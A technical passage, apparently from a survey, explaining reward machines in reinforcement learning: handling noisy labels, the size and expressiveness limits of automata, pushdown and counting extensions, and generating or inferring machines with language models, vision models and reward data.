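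Li and colleagues therefore train a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, to predict the machine state directly from the history. This method is called *temporal dependency modelling* (TDM) in the 2024 paper. The training data pairs histories with the true machine states, so the network can learn that a second dig in the same place adds nothing.

### Red lights and dirty dishes

In a partly visible environment, thresholding and independent updating can give wrong results even if the abstraction model gives the best possible probability for each label. In one of the test environments, a car has to collect a package and return home without running a red light. Its camera only faces forwards, so the car can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. Suppose the light is red 30% of the time. The best guess at each crossing is "not red", so thresholding never records a violation,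 even though the chance of at least one violation after three independent crossings is 66%.

In another environment, a robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. In the 2022 version, each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the robot can't see which ones until it enters the kitchen. After ten steps outside the kitchen, treating each step as independent gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, about 98%, that the dishes were clean at some point, although the correct probability is still 1/3.

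The trained agents exploited these errors. With thresholding, the car often reversed through red lights because this was faster. With independent updating, the cleaning robot often stayed in the foyer until its belief wrongly indicated that the chores were done.

In the 2022 mining experiment, Li and colleagues varied the size of the errors and penalized the robot 0.05 per move. Thresholding worked well with small errors but failed once the probability for any cell fell on the wrong side of 0.5. Independent updating performed poorly overall, usually because the robot kept digging in one cell. A version that accounted for which labels depended on each other was much more robust.

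The 2024 experiments covered mining, driving, cleaning and steering a robot car to touch a pillar of a named colour, chosen from 18. Over eight runs in each environment, Li and colleagues found that TDM learned about as fast as an agent with the true labels and reached about the same final performance. It also predicted the machine state more accurately than the other two methods in all four environments. Agents with memory but no reward machine made little progress.

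In that last comparison, TDM's advantage may come partly from extra supervision rather than the reward machine. In the three environments other than mining, the researchers first trained the abstraction models on 2,000 random episodes with true labels and true machine states. The agents without a machine had no such data.

TDM also loses some of the flexibility that a planning domain provides, because a TDM network predicts the states of one machine and must be retrained for each new one. Thresholding and independent updating can reuse the same label estimates, including those from a vision-language model, for every task. Li and colleagues warn that TDM may work badly if some machine transitions are too rare in the training data.

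### Mistaken labels that no machine can correct

When labels are consistently wrong, an agent can sometimes learn a reward machine that fits them. If a system always reports coffee as mail, for example, a machine that expects mail still works. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, give an example in which learning such a machine is impossible.

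An office has two rows of five cells. The robot starts at the top left and earns 1 for bringing coffee to the office without entering a cell with an obstacle. Poor sensor readings have led to these labels, while the other five cells are empty and have correct labels:

| Cell | True label | Mistaken label |
|---|---|---|
| top row, 2 | coffee | coffee, obstacle |
| top row, 4 | nothing | office |
| bottom row, 2 | obstacle | coffee |
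| bottom row, 3 | obstacle | office, obstacle |
| bottom row, 4 | office | office |

The robot walks along the top row to cell 4 and steps down into the office. It has earned its reward, but the reward machine, though correct for the task, receives the label "obstacle" at the coffee machine and gives no reward.

Changing the machine doesn't help. Suppose the robot takes the same route along the top row but then bumps into the wall above cell 4 and stays there. The mistaken labels are the same as before: nothing, coffee and obstacle, nothing, office, office. The true reward is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, and a machine that reads only these labels must give the same reward in both. (The bump matters. If the robot changed cells at every step, a machine could tell the two "office" cells apart by counting whether the number of steps was odd or even.)

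The only solution is to improve the labels, which Verginis and colleagues do while learning the machine and the policy. For each cell and fact, their algorithm stores the probability that the fact is true in that cell and updates it with Bayes' rule after every sensor reading. If the probability starts at 0.5 and the sensor is right 80% of the time, one positive reading raises it to 0.8 and a second raises it to 0.94.

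The learner uses an older copy of these probabilities and converts them to definite labels at a threshold of 0.5. Whenever the rewards in an episode contradict the current machine, a logic solver finds the smallest machine that fits all the contradicting episodes so far. When the current probabilities differ too much from the older copy, the algorithm replaces the copy and starts again, discarding the machine, the q-values and the stored episodes.

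Verginis and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually finds a machine equivalent to the true one and a policy that accomplishes the task. The proof assumes that episodes are long enough and that, from some point on, the estimated labels are more likely to be right than wrong. A detector that mistakes the same piece of pyrite for gold every time violates the second assumption, because each repeated reading increases the algorithm's confidence in the wrong label.

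### Learning a machine from noisy labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method that instead leaves the label probabilities as they are and learns a machine that doesn't have to fit every episode. The method assumes the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. An earlier version, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), stored its values in tables, which limited it to environments with discrete states. The 2026 version uses neural networks.

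The probabilities come from sensor readings and from how common each event is. In an office with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines, suppose the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. After a positive reading, the probability of coffee is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

About a third of the positive readings are false alarms because so few cells have coffee.

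Learning then proceeds in a loop:

1. The agent acts with its current machine and keeps a belief over the machine's states by independent updating. Its policy receives this belief as an input.
2. The program turns each episode into ten definite sequences of labels by drawing each fact at random with its estimated probability. A coffee reading of 0.65 appears in six or seven of the ten on average.
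3. Sequences that occur often get a higher weight. The program also adds sequences generated from the previous machine, so that rare but valid routes aren't lost.
4. ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples, looks for the machine with the lowest total of its own size and the weights of the sequences it fails to explain.
5. The program starts step 4 only if the final beliefs have been matching the actual outcomes badly, on average, since the last time it learned a machine. After learning a new machine, it trains a new policy.

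The agent also gets extra rewards for progress, calculated from the expected distance between its current machine state and success.

### How well did Prob-IRM work?

The researchers tested three levels of *sensor confidence*, the probability that a detected event really happened: 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, the coffee sensor in the example above would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy. When either coffee or mail could come first, both of their sensors were noisy.

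The office tasks used 50 random maps. In the Water World tasks, the agent moved among twelve drifting balls and had to touch those of certain colours. The table compares Prob-IRM with ISA, an older method that learns a reward machine assuming the labels are perfect, and with Recurrent PPO, which uses memory instead of a reward machine.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | solved at all levels | solved only without noise | not reliably solved |
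| coffee and mail | solved at all levels | solved only without noise | not solved |
| four places in order | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | solved only without noise | not solved |
| three colours in order | solved at all levels | much worse with noise | much slower |
| three colours, partly free order | solved at all levels | much worse with noise | slower, but solved |
| four colours in order | solved at all levels | not solved even without noise | not solved |

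Prob-IRM's final performance was usually close to that of agents given a correct handwritten machine, though it often took longer because it had to learn the machine first. ISA failed on the four-colour task because the new training set-up gave it many contradicting episodes at once and its search for a machine ran out of time, so this failure is not evidence about the effect of noise.

When the researchers made all the sensors noisy in the coffee task, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. At every step, false readings of coffee and office slightly increased the belief that the task was complete, and the program ended an episode when the belief in a terminal state reached 0.5. This could end an episode too early with the handwritten machine, but the machine Prob-IRM learned accumulated the false belief more slowly.

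A further test compared two thresholds, 0.7 and 0.9, with all sensors at 0.8. At 0.7, the agent learned the coffee task well. At 0.9, it rejected every detection and couldn't learn a reward machine.

With sensor confidence at 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and performed very badly with five. Learning the right machine requires enough successful episodes without label errors, and these become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. If each of five detections is real with probability 0.8, all five are real only 33% of the time. Noise also made the search for a machine slower. On the four-place task, ILASP took an average of 0.2% of the total running time without noise and 27% when confidence was 0.8, with a maximum of 75%.

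Prob-IRM also has the weakness of independent updating. If the robot in the example bumps into a wall and stays at the supposed coffee machine for two more steps, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. This had little practical effect in the Prob-IRM experiments. Prob-IRM doesn't use TDM's solution because that solution needs true labels during training.

Because the learner may leave some episodes unexplained, it can also switch between two incomplete machines forever. If a task allows the agent to visit either A or B, a machine that accepts only A may score better than one that accepts both while visits to B are rare. Once visits to B are common enough, the learner may switch to a machine that accepts only B. In the paper's worked example, the early switches take two or three new episodes each, but the switch to the hundredth machine takes about 500 million,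 so endless switching is unlikely in practice.

A learned reward machine can also be wrong when the labels are perfect. If the only route to the office passes the coffee machine, every episode that reaches the office also includes coffee, and Prob-IRM learns a reward machine that requires only reaching the office. That reward machine gives the right rewards until there is a route that avoids the coffee machine. One built from a planning domain would still require the coffee, because the domain lists it as a precondition for delivery.

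## How large do these machines get, and what can they not express?

Plan-based machines can grow exponentially. If a task needs n materials in any order, there are 2ⁿ planning states and even more histories. A machine built from a temporal-logic formula can be far larger still, relative to the formula's length. A finite machine of any size has finite memory, so it cannot express some tasks.

### From a formula to a machine

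Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) describes episodes that end. Its formulas combine facts with "and", "or", "not" and these operators:

- Xφ: there is a next step, and φ is true then.
- Fφ: φ is true now or at some later step.
- Gφ: φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that.

The formula for the coffee task is F(c ∧ F o). Since F includes the present step, a single label {c, o} satisfies this formula, whereas the handwritten coffee machine would still require another visit to the office. To match the handwritten machine, the designer has to write F(c ∧ XF o).

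Alechina and Logan describe the usual route from a formula to a reward machine:

1. A program translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label. It accepts an episode if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state.
2. The program makes the automaton deterministic. Each new state stands for the set of all old states that the automaton could be in.
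3. It adds rewards, such as 1 for entering an accepting terminal state and 0 for ordinary steps.

Steps 1 and 2 can each cause exponential growth. Each state of the first automaton records which parts of the formula still have to come true, so a formula with m parts can produce up to 2ᵐ states. If that automaton has N states, the deterministic automaton can have up to 2^N. Together, the two steps can produce up to 2^(2ᵐ) states, which is why Alechina and Logan warn that the machine can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

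For example, suppose a robot scans any number of parcels, each with a code of n binary digits, and reads one digit per step. At the end it reads a customer's code in the same way. It has succeeded if it scanned a parcel with that code. Let p mark the step before a parcel's code, r the step before the customer's code, and b a digit of 1. The formula is

F(p ∧ ⋀ᵢ [(Xⁱb ∧ F(r ∧ Xⁱb)) ∨ (Xⁱ¬b ∧ F(r ∧ Xⁱ¬b))]),

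where i runs from 1 to n and Xⁱ means i X's in a row. Its length grows only with n².

A nondeterministic automaton needs on the order of 2ⁿ states, because it can guess which parcel will match and store only that parcel's code. A deterministic machine can't guess, so it has to store the set of all codes scanned so far. Each set needs its own state, because any two sets differ in some code, and the customer may ask for that code.

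| Digits | Possible codes | Sets of codes to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

A planning domain with k facts has at most 2ᵏ planning states. For the parcel task, though, it would need a separate fact for every possible code, such as "has scanned a parcel with code 101", so k would be 2ⁿ and the machine would be as large as the one built from the formula. The task needs that many states however one describes it, and the formula is just a shorter description. In simpler tasks, too, the two approaches often give machines of the same size. For collecting n materials in any order, the formula F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F aₙ and the planning domain both give 2ⁿ states.

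The machine that keeps whole histories can grow much larger than the merged machine, whose size is at most exponential in the number of facts, k. If actions can repeat, a single plan may pass through as many as 2ᵏ planning states, and the number of different histories can be exponential in that length. The size of the machine that keeps them can therefore be doubly exponential in k.

### What size costs the learner

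The learner works in the product process, so every machine state adds another copy of the environment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) uses a 15 by 15 grid with four moves and an eight-state machine as a reference case. The grid alone has 225 × 4 = 900 state-action pairs, each with a value to learn, and the machine raises that number to 7,200. The 256-state machine for three-digit parcel codes would raise it to 230,400, and the machine for four-digit codes would raise it to about 59 million.

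Much of this learning is redundant, because the floor is just as slippery before the robot has coffee as afterwards. In symbols, with q for the machine state,

P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(q′ | s′, q).

QR-Max, the algorithm of Trapasso and colleagues, learns the two factors separately. It builds on R-Max, an older algorithm that counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. Until the agent has tried an action often enough in a state, R-Max assigns it the highest possible return, which leads the agent to try it. On the product process, R-Max has to repeat this counting for every machine state. QR-Max counts environment transitions once and uses the counts in all machine states.

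In the experiments, the algorithms treated an environment transition as known after 39 tries. The machine is deterministic, so QR-Max needs only one observation of each machine transition. In the reference case, it needs at most 900 × 39 + 225 × 8 = 36,900 observations, compared with 7,200 × 39 = 280,800 for R-Max. Doubling the machine to 16 states would add 1,800 observations for QR-Max and 280,800 for R-Max.

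The experiments show a similar pattern. Trapasso and colleagues ran several tasks on the same 15 by 15 office map, from delivering coffee to a long task in which the robot visits four places in order, collects mail and coffee, and goes to the office. The table gives the average number of training steps until a statistical test could no longer distinguish the policy from an optimal one.

| Algorithm | Coffee | Long task | Increase |
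|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 501,559 | 5,471,046 | 10.9 times |
| R-Max | 201,731 | 1,581,301 | 7.8 times |
| QRM | 297,975 | 891,160 | 3.0 times |
| QR-Max | 98,663 | 159,597 | 1.6 times |

QRM is given the machine's transitions in advance, while QR-Max only observes the current machine state. A variant of QR-Max that is also given the transitions needed 14,717 steps on the long task (a second table in the paper gives 5,806). QR-Max's largest advantage over QRM came on another map, where a nearby coffee machine gave a reward of 1 and a distant one gave 1,000. QR-Max needed 20,150 steps and QRM 9.9 million, because QRM kept returning to the nearer coffee machine while QR-Max's optimism made it explore. The size of the reward machine had little to do with the difference.

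Trapasso and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, QR-Max acts near-optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps. For rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the proof requires over 13 million tries of each action in each cell, whereas the experiments used 39. QR-Max reduces the number of steps needed in the environment, but not the computation. It still calculates a value for every combination of cell, machine state and action, so a machine with billions of states is still too large for it.

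### Why no finite machine can count

Suppose a robot can take any number of items from a store and must later return the same number. The labels are {take}, {return} and {done}, and the robot should earn a reward of 1 at {done} if the two numbers match and 0 otherwise.

No machine with a finite number N of states gives the right reward in every episode. Of the N + 1 episodes that begin with 0, 1, 2, …, N takes, two must leave the machine in the same state, because there are more episodes than states. Suppose these two have i and j takes. If the robot then returns i items in both episodes and finishes, the machine reads the same labels from the same state, so it gives the same reward. But the right reward is 1 in the episode with i takes and 0 in the episode with j takes.

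A pattern is *regular* if a finite machine can recognise it. Every LTLf formula translates into a finite automaton, so no LTLf formula can describe the counting task either. A planning domain with a finite set of true-or-false facts has the same limit.

The proof assumes that the count has no upper limit. If the store holds 100 items, a machine with 101 counting states and a terminal state is enough. Any episode with a maximum length sets such a limit, so in practice the question is usually whether the finite machine would be too large to learn with. The proof also assumes that labels describe only single events. If the environment provided the label "the robot holds nothing from the store", a small machine could check it at the end, because the environment would already track the count.

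### Adding a stack

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, which is a list of symbols that the machine can read and change only at the top. Each transition and its reward depend on the machine state, the label and the top symbol. The transition replaces the top symbol with a string of symbols, which may be empty.

For the counting task, the machine starts with a marker # at the bottom of the stack. It adds a token at each {take} and removes one at each {return}. At {done} it gives a reward of 1 if # is on top and 0 otherwise. One working state is enough for any number of items.

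A stack can also store the order of events. In the paper's main example, an agent walks through a maze to a treasure and has to return by the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way back, the top symbol is always the last move the agent hasn't yet undone, so the agent has to reverse it. Pushdown machines cover all *deterministic context-free* patterns, a class that includes nested structures such as matching brackets.

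The stack enlarges the product process because its contents become part of the state. With four directions, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks of up to 20 moves. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train policies whose input includes only the top k symbols of the stack. With k = 1, the maze agent has to distinguish only five cases, the four directions and an empty stack. This is enough because the top symbol determines the next move back.

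The results depended heavily on how much of the stack the agent saw. The agent that saw only the top symbol learned to complete the task in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, while the agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the 5 by 5 maze. In another test, agents trained on four deliveries per episode and then had to make eight. Those that used a hierarchy of policies learned to do this reliably, which would be difficult with a finite machine with states for only four deliveries.

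Seeing less of the stack can also worsen the best policy available to the agent. In a cleaning task, the stack contained one symbol for each paint stain, up to five, and the agent had to request the right amount of soap. Only the agent that could see all five symbols always got it right. To test whether the top k symbols are enough, Varricchione and colleagues suggest limiting the stack's length, computing the optimal values, and checking that situations with the same top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions. Passing this test is sufficient but not necessary. In the maze, if the reward comes at the end and γ is below 1, a longer way back has a lower value even when the next move is the same, so the test would reject a k that works.

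### Adding counters or numbers

Bester and colleagues introduced counting reward automata, which have counters instead of a stack. A transition can add to a counter, subtract from it, and check whether it is zero. One counter is enough for the store task, and a pushdown machine can simulate any automaton with one counter. With two or more counters, the automaton is as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, so it can recognise patterns that no machine with a single stack can.

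The learner's state then includes the counter values. For the store task this adds one case per item, but a route through a maze has to be encoded in a counter as a single large number. In the maze experiment of Varricchione and colleagues, ordinary Q-learning with counters succeeded only in the 5 by 5 maze, and a version with counterfactual experiences never succeeded. The comparison is somewhat unfair to counters, because the automaton could add only a fixed amount per transition. Updating the number therefore took exponentially many operations, and the researchers stopped episodes that ran too long. The agents with counters also had to use the full number, while the successful pushdown agent observed only a single symbol.

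Counters did better in a counting task from Bester and colleagues. An agent repeatedly visits cell A, which has a 50% chance of turning into B after each visit. It then has to visit C as often as it visited A. The agent with counters and counterfactual experiences learned this task, as did the pushdown agent that saw only the top symbol on its stack. An agent can visit A any number of times, but it makes more than ten visits in only about one episode in a thousand, so a finite machine that counted to ten would almost always give the right reward.

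Numeric reward machines (2024) add numbers to the machine's input rather than its memory. For example, such a machine can read the distance to the gold and reward the agent for getting closer. It could handle the store task only if the environment reported how many items the robot still had to return. Task monitors, an earlier type of automaton from 2019, did store numbers, but Varricchione and colleagues point out that these numbers were used to measure how fully the agent had completed a subtask and to calculate denser rewards.

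### Describing objects by their properties

Another way to deal with size is to write the same machine more compactly. Suppose an agent must visit all yellow checkpoints and then a goal. An ordinary machine needs a state for every subset of yellow checkpoints visited, so six checkpoints require 64 states, plus one for success. The first-order reward machine in *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) instead has a single transition with the condition "for all X, if X is yellow, the agent has visited X". Another kind of condition, "there is a blue X here", replaces a list of all blue checkpoints.

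To evaluate "for all", the machine keeps a buffer of everything the agent has observed since the machine entered its current state, and empties the buffer when it changes state. Without the buffer's contents, a policy couldn't depend on which checkpoints remained, so Ardon and colleagues add one bit per yellow checkpoint to the learner's input. Six checkpoints give 64 combinations of bits, so the growth is now in the learner's input instead of the machine.

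The compact form makes the machine much easier to find automatically. The table shows how long ILASP, the logic-based learner that Prob-IRM also uses, took to find the correct machine from recorded episodes, with a one-hour limit.

| Task | Ordinary machine | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| all yellow, then goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| any green except one, then goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
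| any blue, all yellow, checkpoint 7, goal | not found | 12.8 s |

In the second task, both machines have the same number of states, which explains the similar times. In the third task, the ordinary machine would have needed only two more states than the first-order one, but twice as many transitions.

On a map with a fixed set of objects, an ordinary reward machine can express any reward that a first-order one can. The advantage of a first-order machine is that it works on maps with different numbers of objects. Ardon and colleagues moved a machine from a map with two yellow checkpoints to maps with four and six, and retrained only the policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints, which was much faster than training from scratch. The transfer worked because each machine state had its own policy, and it failed when they used one policy for the whole machine.

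### Machines that call other machines

Large tasks often repeat a subtask. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) let one machine call another on a transition and continue once the called machine succeeds. To make a book in their version of CraftWorld, for instance, the top machine calls one machine for paper and one for leather, in either order, and then waits for a final event. Other tasks can reuse the paper machine.

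A hierarchy of reward machines can be exponentially smaller than an equivalent single machine. Suppose each machine has three states in a row, and both of its transitions call the machine one level below, except at the lowest level, where each transition is a single event. With h levels, the hierarchy has 3h states, while the single machine needs 2ʰ + 1. For ten levels, that is 30 states instead of 1,025.

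Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, so hierarchies can't express any additional tasks. This holds because they don't allow a machine to call itself, directly or through others, which puts a fixed limit on the number of unfinished calls. With recursion, the list of unfinished calls could grow without limit, like the stack of a pushdown automaton.

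In experiments with handwritten machines, agents learned the two harder tasks, making a book and a quill and making a cake, faster with a hierarchy than with a single machine. The hierarchy made little difference on a simpler task, collecting a bucket of milk. Because the agents learned a separate policy for each call, they could miss the best way to complete the whole task, as agents with options can.

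### Which of these can a planner build?

The plan-based constructions that Alechina and Logan list all produce ordinary finite machines. In the experiments described above, people wrote the pushdown machines and counting automata by hand. First-order machines and hierarchies were either handwritten or learned from recorded episodes. Varricchione and colleagues leave the automatic construction of pushdown machines to future work. They suggest starting from LR(k) grammars, which programmers use to describe the syntax of programming languages and which existing methods translate into pushdown automata.

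Counters seem closer to planning because some planners accept numeric facts. A domain could state that "take" adds 1 to the number of items held and "return" subtracts 1, and each effect would translate directly into a change to a counter. Finding the plans is difficult, however, because two unlimited counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so no planner can decide in every case whether a plan exists. A designer would have to limit the numbers, which makes the machine finite again, or restrict what the actions can do with them.

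## Can the abstraction itself be produced automatically?

A planner can find the possible orderings of a task's steps, but a person still has to write the planning domain and the labelling function. Since 2025, researchers have used language models to turn written task descriptions into reward machines, and vision models or trained classifiers to supply the labels. Other methods infer the machine from rewards, or from the behaviour of an agent that already performs the task.

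Most of these methods generate the reward machine directly, without a planning domain. SCALAR is an exception, because a language model writes its planning actions. Skipping the planning domain saves work, but it also removes the search for alternative plans, so a generated machine may allow only the first order of steps the model generated.

### From a task description to a machine and code

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write the whole specification. The model receives a description of the task and an image of the environment, and writes the reward machine, a Python function for each event, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up the key". A second model, the critic, checks the result for missing events, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit. The first model then revises its answer. A person can replace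 the critic in any round.

For a task in which the agent needs a key to open a door and reach a goal, three rounds produced this machine without human help:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | agent has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | agent no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ | agent is at the goal | u₃ | 1 |

The function for the first event checks whether the simulator's variable for the carried object contains a key. These labels are exact if the code is correct, but the code needs access to the environment's internal state, and someone has to list the relevant variables in the prompt. Parac, Ardon and colleagues object that this access may not exist when an agent sees only images or acts in the real world.

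The learner receives the current state's instruction as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, so a single network can apply what it learned from one instruction to the other. In one test, an agent solved a new task without further training because it had already practised similar subgoals in two other tasks.

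The generated machines also made hard tasks learnable. In three long tasks with keys, doors and obstacles, DQN with a generated machine earned nearly the full reward. Plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose the actions made no progress. In a Minecraft-like 3D world that rewards only the final diamond, an agent with a generated machine learned the whole sequence from wood to diamond, while the same learner without one made almost no progress. None of the comparisons included a handwritten machine, so they show the value of intermediate rewards more clearly than the quality of the generated machines.

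### Errors in the generated machines

People had to correct the reward machines in three of the settings that Creus Castanyer and colleagues report. One machine did not account for the agent dropping its key, and another gave too few intermediate rewards. The third was for a robot arm that had to move objects, but its rewards led the arm to grasp an object and hold it in place. A person changed that machine's reward values but kept its events.

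The published reward machine for the robot arm still contains a loop with positive net reward. The agent receives 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it. Letting go carries a penalty of 0.4 and returns the machine to its initial state, so each round yields 0.2. Ignoring discounting and the environment's own reward, twelve rounds yield 2.4, more than the 2.3 for carrying a grasped object to its destination. Raising the penalty for letting go to 0.6 would reduce the loop's net reward to zero.

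This matters because the paper's optimality result assumes that no loop has a positive total reward, and the paper states that all its machines meet this condition. The proof is also only a sketch and ignores discounting, which can lead an agent to take a longer route to collect an intermediate reward. In most tasks, agents trained with this machine still succeeded more often than those given only the final reward, so the loop did not dominate training.

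The machine for the diamond task has a different mistake. Its transitions form the chain wood, stone, iron, diamond, but its reward list attaches all four rewards to transitions out of the first state. Read literally, the machine gives 0.25 for wood and nothing for the diamond. The agent's success suggests the training program interpreted the list differently.

To measure errors on a larger scale, the researchers had several open models write specifications for 1,000 grid tasks and used another language model to judge the results. Larger models produced correct specifications more often. Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than at writing the labelling code. These scores depend on the judge detecting mistakes like the two above, which are easy to miss in a machine that looks sensible.

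### Images instead of simulator variables

RM-VLM (Parac, Ardon and colleagues) takes its labels from images. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B generates one shared set of propositions from all the task descriptions for an environment, then generates a reward machine for each task. If a task has independent parts, it generates a small machine for each part, and a program combines them by tracking all their states at once.

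The researchers tested this on twelve tasks with ten runs each. They compared each machine with an expert's by checking whether the same shortest label sequences, up to 15 labels long, complete the task in both.

| What the model received and wrote | Equivalent machines |
|---|---|
| expert's propositions, one machine per independent part | 120 of 120 |
| expert's propositions, a single machine for the whole task | 87 of 120 |
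| its own propositions, one machine per independent part | 114 of 120 |

Thirty of the 33 failures with a single machine came from three robot tasks with several valid orders, such as opening a drawer and a window. The model got none of those right, apparently because it encoded one order and left out the others. Separate machines together allow every order because the program can advance either one first. The six failures in the last row were malformed machines, for example with two possible next states for the same label.

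The same model then labels frames from recorded episodes by answering one question at a time, such as "Is the drawer open?". In a 3D world where the propositions are events, the model must identify the frame in which an object disappears, and a program matches the answer to the nearest pickup action. Querying the large model at every training step would be too slow, so a small network learns to reproduce its labels.

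Label quality depended heavily on the question. In a simple grid world, 99.6% of the labels were correct. These are some results for the robot:

| Proposition | Correct labels | Frames in which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| cube is in the drawer | 99.3% | 17.0% |
| drawer is unlocked | 98.3% | 51.8% |
| drawer is open | 74.6% | 31.9% |
| window is fully open | 59.0% | 36.1% |

On the question about the window, the model was right less often than if it had always answered "no", which would have been correct 63.9% of the time. A locked handle is red and easy to recognise, but a fully open window looks much like a partly open one.

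The policies were often good despite these errors. The table gives success rates for the robot, averaged over five training runs. The methods in the third column had no reward machine and instead imitated the recorded behaviour or used the vision model to assess progress or success on the whole task.

| Task | RM-VLM | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the drawer and the window | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
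| close and lock both | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| put the cube in the drawer | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| put the cube in the drawer, open the window | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

RM-VLM tolerates bad labels by keeping a probability for each machine state. It uses measured error rates and the fact that a locked window can't open, so the reliable lock labels compensate for the unreliable window labels. When the program treated every label as correct, success on the first task fell to 0.59. The closing and locking task remained difficult because it depends on recognising a closed drawer and window. A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on that task with the same labels, but did worse on both cube tasks.

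The policy experiments used propositions, machines and prior knowledge supplied by experts, and error rates measured by comparing the model's labels with the true ones, so they did not test the complete path from text to behaviour. In separate tests, the generated versions usually matched the experts'. The complete system might therefore do about as well, but a malformed machine would have to be caught before training.

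### Learning what the symbols mean

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a formal machine and learns the labelling function from examples. It trains a classifier on recorded trajectories in which every state is labelled with the propositions that are true in it. The agent can then practise any task expressed in those propositions without an external reward, because it labels the states and runs the machine itself.

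A classifier alone isn't enough if the agent rarely reaches anything worth labelling. The system therefore also learns, for each proposition and its negation, how close each environment state is to making it true. Let V_φ(s) be the estimated discounted value of satisfying condition φ from state s, so that a certain success after k steps counts as γᵏ. For a machine without rewards on its self-loops, the value of a pair ⟨s, u⟩ is approximately

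V(s, u) ≈ max [V_φ(s) · (r + γv(u′))],

where the maximum is over the transitions out of u, each with its condition φ, reward r and next state u′, and v(u′) is a rough value computed from the machine alone. The agent gets an extra reward when this estimate rises. For conditions with "or", the system uses the largest value of the parts, and for "and" the smallest.

Taking the smallest value can be misleading. Suppose an agent needs wood and iron, with wood three steps to the left and iron three steps to the right. With γ = 0.9, each has a value of 0.9³, about 0.73, so that is also the estimate for having both. The correct value is only 0.9⁹, about 0.39, because the agent has to walk three steps one way and six back. If it takes a step towards the wood, the iron is four steps away and the estimate drops to 0.66, even though this is the first step of a fastest route. Parac, Ardon and colleagues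 use the same rule and found that it sometimes produced misleading rewards in their grid world.

Adding rewards of the form γV(s′, u′) − V(s, u) leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the estimates V are poor. Li and colleagues left out the γ in their experiments because this worked better, but leaving it out weakens that guarantee.

In the grid world, the agent learned from 5,000 episodes of random movement to visit three objects in order every time, whereas imitating the data directly succeeded in about 5% of episodes. For a simulated robot with drawers and boxes, the researchers recorded 350 trajectories by remote control, none of which involved deliberately handling more than one box. The agent still learned to pick up three boxes in a required order. It also learned to hold a box for 1,538 steps on average, compared with 736 in the best recording. Without the estimates of closeness,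 the robot learned none of its three tasks.

The data requirement is modest, but someone has to choose the propositions and label the examples. These experiments used a handwritten labelling function. Human annotators could replace it, and so could a vision model, since RM-VLM's labels led to the same final performance as true labels in the grid world.

Li and colleagues also tested whether language models could write the reward machines. GPT-4o succeeded in all five attempts on three tasks but failed every time on a fourth, which required visiting six objects under ordering rules. Each failed attempt had one wrong transition. OpenAI's o3 made no errors on the four tasks. In the 2026 tests of RM-VLM, Gemma-4-31B wrote an equivalent machine for the six-object task in all ten runs when given the expert's propositions.

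### Inferring a machine from rewards

If the environment already gives the right rewards, a program can look for a reward machine that explains them. Zhe Xu, Ivan Gavran and colleagues introduced an early method for this in 2019, called joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP). It works like the method of Verginis and colleagues, except that it assumes the labels are correct. The agent starts with a trivial machine, and the program replaces the machine each time it finds a counterexample, which is an episode whose rewards contradict the current machine.

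In the coffee corridor, suppose the first successful episode has the labels office, nothing, coffee, nothing, office and earns 1 at the end. A machine with one state can't produce these rewards, because the office label earns 0 the first time and 1 the second. Two states are enough, but the solver might return a machine that rewards the second visit to the office and ignores the coffee. When the robot leaves the office and returns without coffee, this machine predicts 1 but the robot gets 0, which gives the program a new counterexample.

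Rewards can identify a machine only up to its behaviour on episodes that can occur, so no experience will distinguish two machines that differ only after an impossible sequence of labels. The method also needs a labelling function and an environment that already rewards the task, so it can discover the structure of an existing task but not define a new one.

### Inferring a machine from behaviour

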